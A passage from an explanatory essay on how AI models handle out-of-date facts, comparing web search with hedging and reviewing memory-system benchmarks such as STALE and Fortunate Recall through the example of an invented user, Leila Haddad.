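A developer could argue that grading doubt this way is a temporary fix. A search finds the new name, whereas a hedge leaves the reader to check the old one. If searching becomes easy enough, a model can look up every fact that might have changed, regardless of whether a job lasts three years or six. In the formula, when s is zero, a search is worthwhile as soon as the doubt exceeds q.

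Some evidence suggests that models can search this routinely. When Anthropic tested more than 600 prompts about the American midterm elections, Claude Opus 4.7 searched on 92% of them and Sonnet 4.6 on 95%. Most search-equipped models in *BlindToChange* were nearly always right when asked directly whether a particular person had died.

But the three example prompts that Anthropic published all mention 2026, which makes the need for a search obvious. The figures also measure only whether the models searched, not whether their answers were right. In *BlindToChange*, Opus 4.7 often ran no search when a request depended on someone being alive but didn't ask about it. An estimate of how likely the person is to have died would be a reason to search even when the model fails to detect that dependence.

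Search isn't always available. Anthropic says that its published prompts apply to some chats with web search turned off, and that it doesn't publish the versions for chats with search on. The published instructions to warn that information about office holders may be outdated are therefore for chats where Claude can't look up the current one.

Newer information doesn't automatically give a model the right amount of confidence, either. When Zhang and Choi gave DPR the 2021 copy of Wikipedia instead of the 2018 one, its accuracy rose from 17.1% to 19.6%, and its expected calibration error fell from 0.433 to 0.370. With the 2018 copy, lowering DPR's confidence according to how long each fact was likely to last reduced the error to 0.235. DPR is weak by today's standards, and a modern search would improve accuracy far more, but a model would still need to estimate how long a fact lasts to decide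 how much to trust a two-year-old page.

For well-known people, routine search probably removes most of the need for hedging. Suppose a search would find an obituary for 90% of deaths among people as prominent as Agnes Holm. If it finds none for her, the probability that she has died falls from 7.8% to 0.8%, and the model can say she is alive with little risk of error. For a retired schoolteacher of the same age, a search might find only 20% of deaths. Finding no obituary then lowers the probability only to 6.3%, so the model should still say when the teacher was last known to be alive.

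## How should an assistant treat what it remembers about its own user?

Many assistants store facts from conversations and use them in later ones. Suppose that on 1 June 2026 a teacher, Leila Haddad, tells her assistant that she is allergic to peanuts, works at Moorside School, lives in Leeds and is flying to Lisbon next week. She uses the assistant again in December.

Some of the reasoning about public figures still applies. On the curve fitted earlier to American jobs, Leila has about an 87% chance of still working at the school six months later. But if she has left, a web search probably won't show it. The assistant's only source is usually what she has told it, and few people report a change just to keep an assistant's records accurate. The assistant doesn't need to consider whether she has died, though, and it can ask her for current information.

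The trip is different because it has a date. "Next week" is ambiguous without the date of the conversation, so the assistant should store "flight to Lisbon planned for 8 June 2026". By December the trip is no longer upcoming, even if Leila never mentioned it again, but the stored note doesn't show whether she went.

### Changes the user never announces

In October, Leila asks for help setting up gas and electricity in a new flat in Bristol. She doesn't mention Leeds, but she has probably moved, and probably left her school too.

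In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants notice such changes. They built 400 scenarios with a language model, and experts reviewed and edited them. In some, the new statement concerns the same attribute as the old one, as when a user who lives in Seattle signs a lease in Portland. In others, it indirectly affects a different attribute, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. The chat histories also contain unrelated conversations and are up to 150,000 tokens long.

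Each scenario comes with three requests. For the cyclist, they are:

- **Direct:** Does the user still commute by bike?
- **False premise:** Since the user rides every day, can you create a maintenance plan?
- **Indirect:** Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

The table averages the scores for the two kinds of change. LightMem and CUPMEM are memory systems that both run on GPT-4o-mini.

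| System | Direct | False premise | Indirect | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMEM | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Knock-on changes, where a new statement about one attribute makes a remembered fact about another out of date, were harder. On direct questions, Gemini scored 92% when the new statement concerned the same attribute as the remembered fact and 69% when it concerned a different one. These models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

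The false-premise scores are hard to interpret. A real user who says they ride every day has just supplied the newest evidence, and the leg may have healed. A good answer would mention the injury, but it needn't insist that the user is wrong. Some of the other inferences are also doubtful. In one scenario, a bark scorpion in the user's boot is meant to be a sign that they no longer live in Portland, but they could be on holiday. Because every scenario contains a change, the test doesn't measure how often a system discards a memory that is still true.

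In most of its failures, LightMem still found the new information. When a new statement arrived, the system compared it with the three most similar stored memories, which included the outdated one 60.5% of the time. But it marked only 3.3% of those outdated memories as needing an update. Both versions stayed in the store, and the old one usually ranked first for direct questions.

Chao and colleagues' own system, CUPMEM, updates memories when the new statement arrives. A language model keeps, retires or replaces each related memory, or marks it as unknown. It also checks memories that the change might affect indirectly. CUPMEM would replace Leeds with Bristol as Leila's home and mark her employer as unknown, since she may have a new job or none. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, but did worse than Gemini on indirect requests, which are probably the most common kind in practice.

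A system like this has to recognise when two statements are about the same thing. Deng and Sinchaisri (2026) measured the effect of this in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*. They gave each changeable fact a label, such as one person's meeting time, and let a new value replace the old one with the same label. None of 1,200 prompts then contained an outdated value for the requested fact, compared with 70.3% when the system ignored the labels.

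Mistakes in labelling cause two problems. If the system misses a match, Leeds stays in the store as Leila's current city. If it makes a false match, it can retire a fact that is still true. When 20% of matches were missed, outdated values appeared in 37% of prompts. A 20% false-match rate removed the current value in 22.5% of cases. On LongMemEval, a public set of chat histories without labels, the models detected at most 6.2% of revisions. A memory marked "active" may therefore be out of date because the system missed its replacement.

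### Facts that get replaced and facts that lapse

An assistant also needs to track when facts expire, because some end without a new value to replace them. Leila's city stays the same until she moves to another, but her trip ends without another replacing it, and "Leila had soup for lunch today" is out of date the next day.

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Some Memories Must Fade*, call the first kind "contested" and the second "transient". They tested both on memories stored in a model's weights, where a developer can't simply delete a line of text. Their system adds a small set of extra weights to a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. Each memory occupies two of 32 columns in these weights, and each column fades at its own rate:

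strength after t days = original strength × exp(−t/τ).

A small controller determines whether to store a fact, how strongly to store it, and which of five values of τ, ranging from 25 to 20,000 days, to use. A separate component learns to answer "Unknown" when the stored trace is weak or missing.

The test used 15 simulated users and 4,584 questions. The model should recall a fact while it holds and abstain after it expires. The best standard method for teaching a model new facts without losing old ones recalled 82% of valid facts but never abstained on expired ones. The new system recalled 68% and abstained correctly 59% of the time when it was given the correct column for each fact. Its accuracy, averaged over five classes of fact, was 60%, compared with 56% when it had to work out the columns itself.

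When all facts faded at the same rate, the 60% fell to 48%. The model kept recalling transient facts after they had expired and abstained on only 9% of them.

The system recalled only 33% of the facts that should last longest while they were still valid, because two memories can share a column and the later one sets how fast the column fades. Storing what Leila ate for lunch, for example, could make the assistant forget her allergy. Reserving separate columns for lasting facts raised recall to 70% but required twice the storage.

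Keeping memories as ordinary text avoids that problem, but a system still needs information on how long each memory stays accurate. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh found that giving a text-based system the true lifetimes raised its score from 50% to 64% with the same small model, and from 53% to 82% with a much larger one.

What a fact is about only partly predicts how long it will stay true, since one user may keep a habit for years and another for a week. In simulated life histories written by Gemini 3.7 Flash, the content of facts explained about 36% of the variation in their stability, though that figure partly reflects how the simulation varied its users.

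### Learning a lifetime for each kind of memory

Instead of choosing lifetimes by hand, a system can estimate them from records of past changes. Karhade uses two measurements: f, how often someone records a fact, and c, how much the value differs from one record to the next. The typical lifetime is

τ = exp(θ₀ + θ₁f + θ₂c + θ₃fc),

where the system fits the four θ values to the data. Each kind of fact then gets its own Weibull curve.

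Measuring f and c separately matters because a rarely mentioned fact may be one of the most lasting. A hospital may record a patient's blood pressure every day and a genetic mutation only once, but the mutation will still be there in five years. Similarly, Leila may mention her school every week and her allergy only once. Karhade's method counts a repeated value as confirmation and ends a value's lifetime only when a clearly different value appears.

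A single mention gives no information about c, because there is no other mention to compare it with. The assistant would have to estimate the lifetime of Leila's allergy from other users, as Karhade's model does, and adjust the estimate as she says more.

The evidence for these lifetimes comes from the 107 Wikipedia articles and the simulated patients described earlier, not from conversations with assistants. In the patient records, the method put employment in the same group as blood pressure and medication, with a median lifetime of 365 days. It put weight and breathing rate in another group, with a median of 371 days. Both lifetimes are probably close to a year because the simulated patients have a check-up about once a year. American workers' jobs last much longer than that, so the method may have learned how often someone updates the record rather than how often the fact changes.

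The case against using one rate for every fact is stronger than the case for these particular lifetimes. In the search test described earlier, using a single rate did 18 times worse than ignoring age.

### How long a memory stays relevant and how long it stays true

The system in *Fortunate Recall* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) sorts facts into ten categories plus "other", each with a half-life set by hand. The half-life is 19 days for facts about identity, which include a person's employer, 12 days for health, 6 for preferences and 4 for logistics. The system treats chronic conditions more like identity.

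After six months, a fact with a 19-day half-life has about 0.1% of its original weight, but going by time alone, there is an 87% chance that Leila still works at Moorside School. The numbers differ so much because the half-life controls how readily a memory comes up in conversation and doesn't estimate how long people keep their jobs.

Mullick and Tüzün arrived at 19 days by fixing a ranking problem. In an earlier version, identity facts had a half-life of about 289 days and logistics facts less than one day. Identity facts then filled 64% of the top five places in search results, whatever the question was, though a user who asks about dinner plans doesn't need to see their profession first. Bringing the rates closer together reduced that share to about 30%.

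Multiplying or dividing the half-life by four hardly changed the search results for ten of the eleven categories. After a few months, nearly all the weights are close to zero, and the ranking depends mostly on how well a memory matches the question. The system also sets a minimum score for strong matches in stable categories, so an old allergy can still come up when someone asks about food.

Separate rules determine whether a fact is still true. "Moved to London" replaces "lives in Istanbul", but "thinking about moving to London" is kept alongside it. A deadline or flight gains weight as its date approaches and loses it afterward. A half-life can't produce that pattern because it only lowers a fact's weight with age.

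The rules for replaced, expired and withdrawn facts seem to matter more for correct answers than the categories do. Mullick and Tüzün tested their system on 516 questions about 40 invented people. When they removed the categories and their half-lives but kept the rules, the number of correct answers didn't change significantly. However, the share of confabulated answers, which here includes confident use of outdated facts, doubled from 12% to 24%. The full system avoided many of these by abstaining, which it did on about 42% of the questions.

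On BEAM, a test that other researchers built, the categories no longer clearly reduced confabulation. With all the rules and half-lives switched off, the system answered 135 of 280 questions correctly, slightly more than the full system's 131. This was mainly because the system had filed different facts under the same label and retired values that were still current, which is the false-match problem that Deng and Sinchaisri found.

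An assistant can also lose information by combining relevance and truth into one score, as Karhade's ranking does by multiplying them. Suppose Leila asks for a dentist near her home. Her stored city has a relevance of 0.9 and, after the message about the Bristol flat, perhaps a 0.3 chance of still being right. Her sister's name has a relevance of 0.3 and a 0.9 chance of being right. Both products are 0.27, but the assistant should check the city and ignore her sister's name.

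### When to ask

Asking takes a little of the user's time, but it usually establishes whether a memory is still correct. As with abstention, asking is better than silently relying on the memory when the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the harm of acting on it if it is wrong, exceeds the inconvenience of the question.

Suppose the assistant is 80% sure that Leila now lives in Bristol, and we score the inconvenience of asking her at 2 points. If suggesting a restaurant in the wrong city scores 5 points, asking is worthwhile only when the chance of being wrong is above 40%. At 20%, the assistant can write "I've assumed you're in Bristol now" and let her correct it. If sending a parcel to the wrong city scores 100 points, the threshold falls to 2%, so the assistant should confirm the address first.

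The allergy doesn't fit this rule, because one possible mistake is much worse than the other. A recipe with peanuts could kill Leila if she is still allergic. If she no longer is, a recipe without them loses her perhaps 1 point, which is less than she would lose by being asked. The assistant should keep avoiding peanuts without asking each time, and it shouldn't give the memory less weight just because months have passed.

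If Leila mentions that she had chicken satay last night, the assistant should ask whether she still has her peanut allergy. Satay sauce usually contains peanuts, so this is the kind of indirect evidence that *STALE* rewards a system for noticing. But the restaurant may have used a different sauce, so the assistant should not suggest anything with peanuts until it has asked. Mullick and Tüzün's design similarly flags health and financial facts for confirmation when they conflict with what the system already knows.

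The assistant can wait to ask whether Leila still works at Moorside School until a task depends on the answer. It has no reason to ask when she wants a film recommendation, but it should ask before drafting a letter to her head teacher. It doesn't need to confirm the Lisbon trip at all, though it shouldn't write "after your trip to Lisbon" unless she has said that she went.

None of these benchmarks measures whether an assistant asks at the right time, or how many questions users will put up with. The costs above are invented, so a developer would have to measure the real ones.

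When Leila answers, the assistant should store the date of her answer with the fact, because the elapsed time restarts from then. If the assistant writes "since you live in Leeds" and she doesn't object, it should keep the old date, because she may not have noticed.
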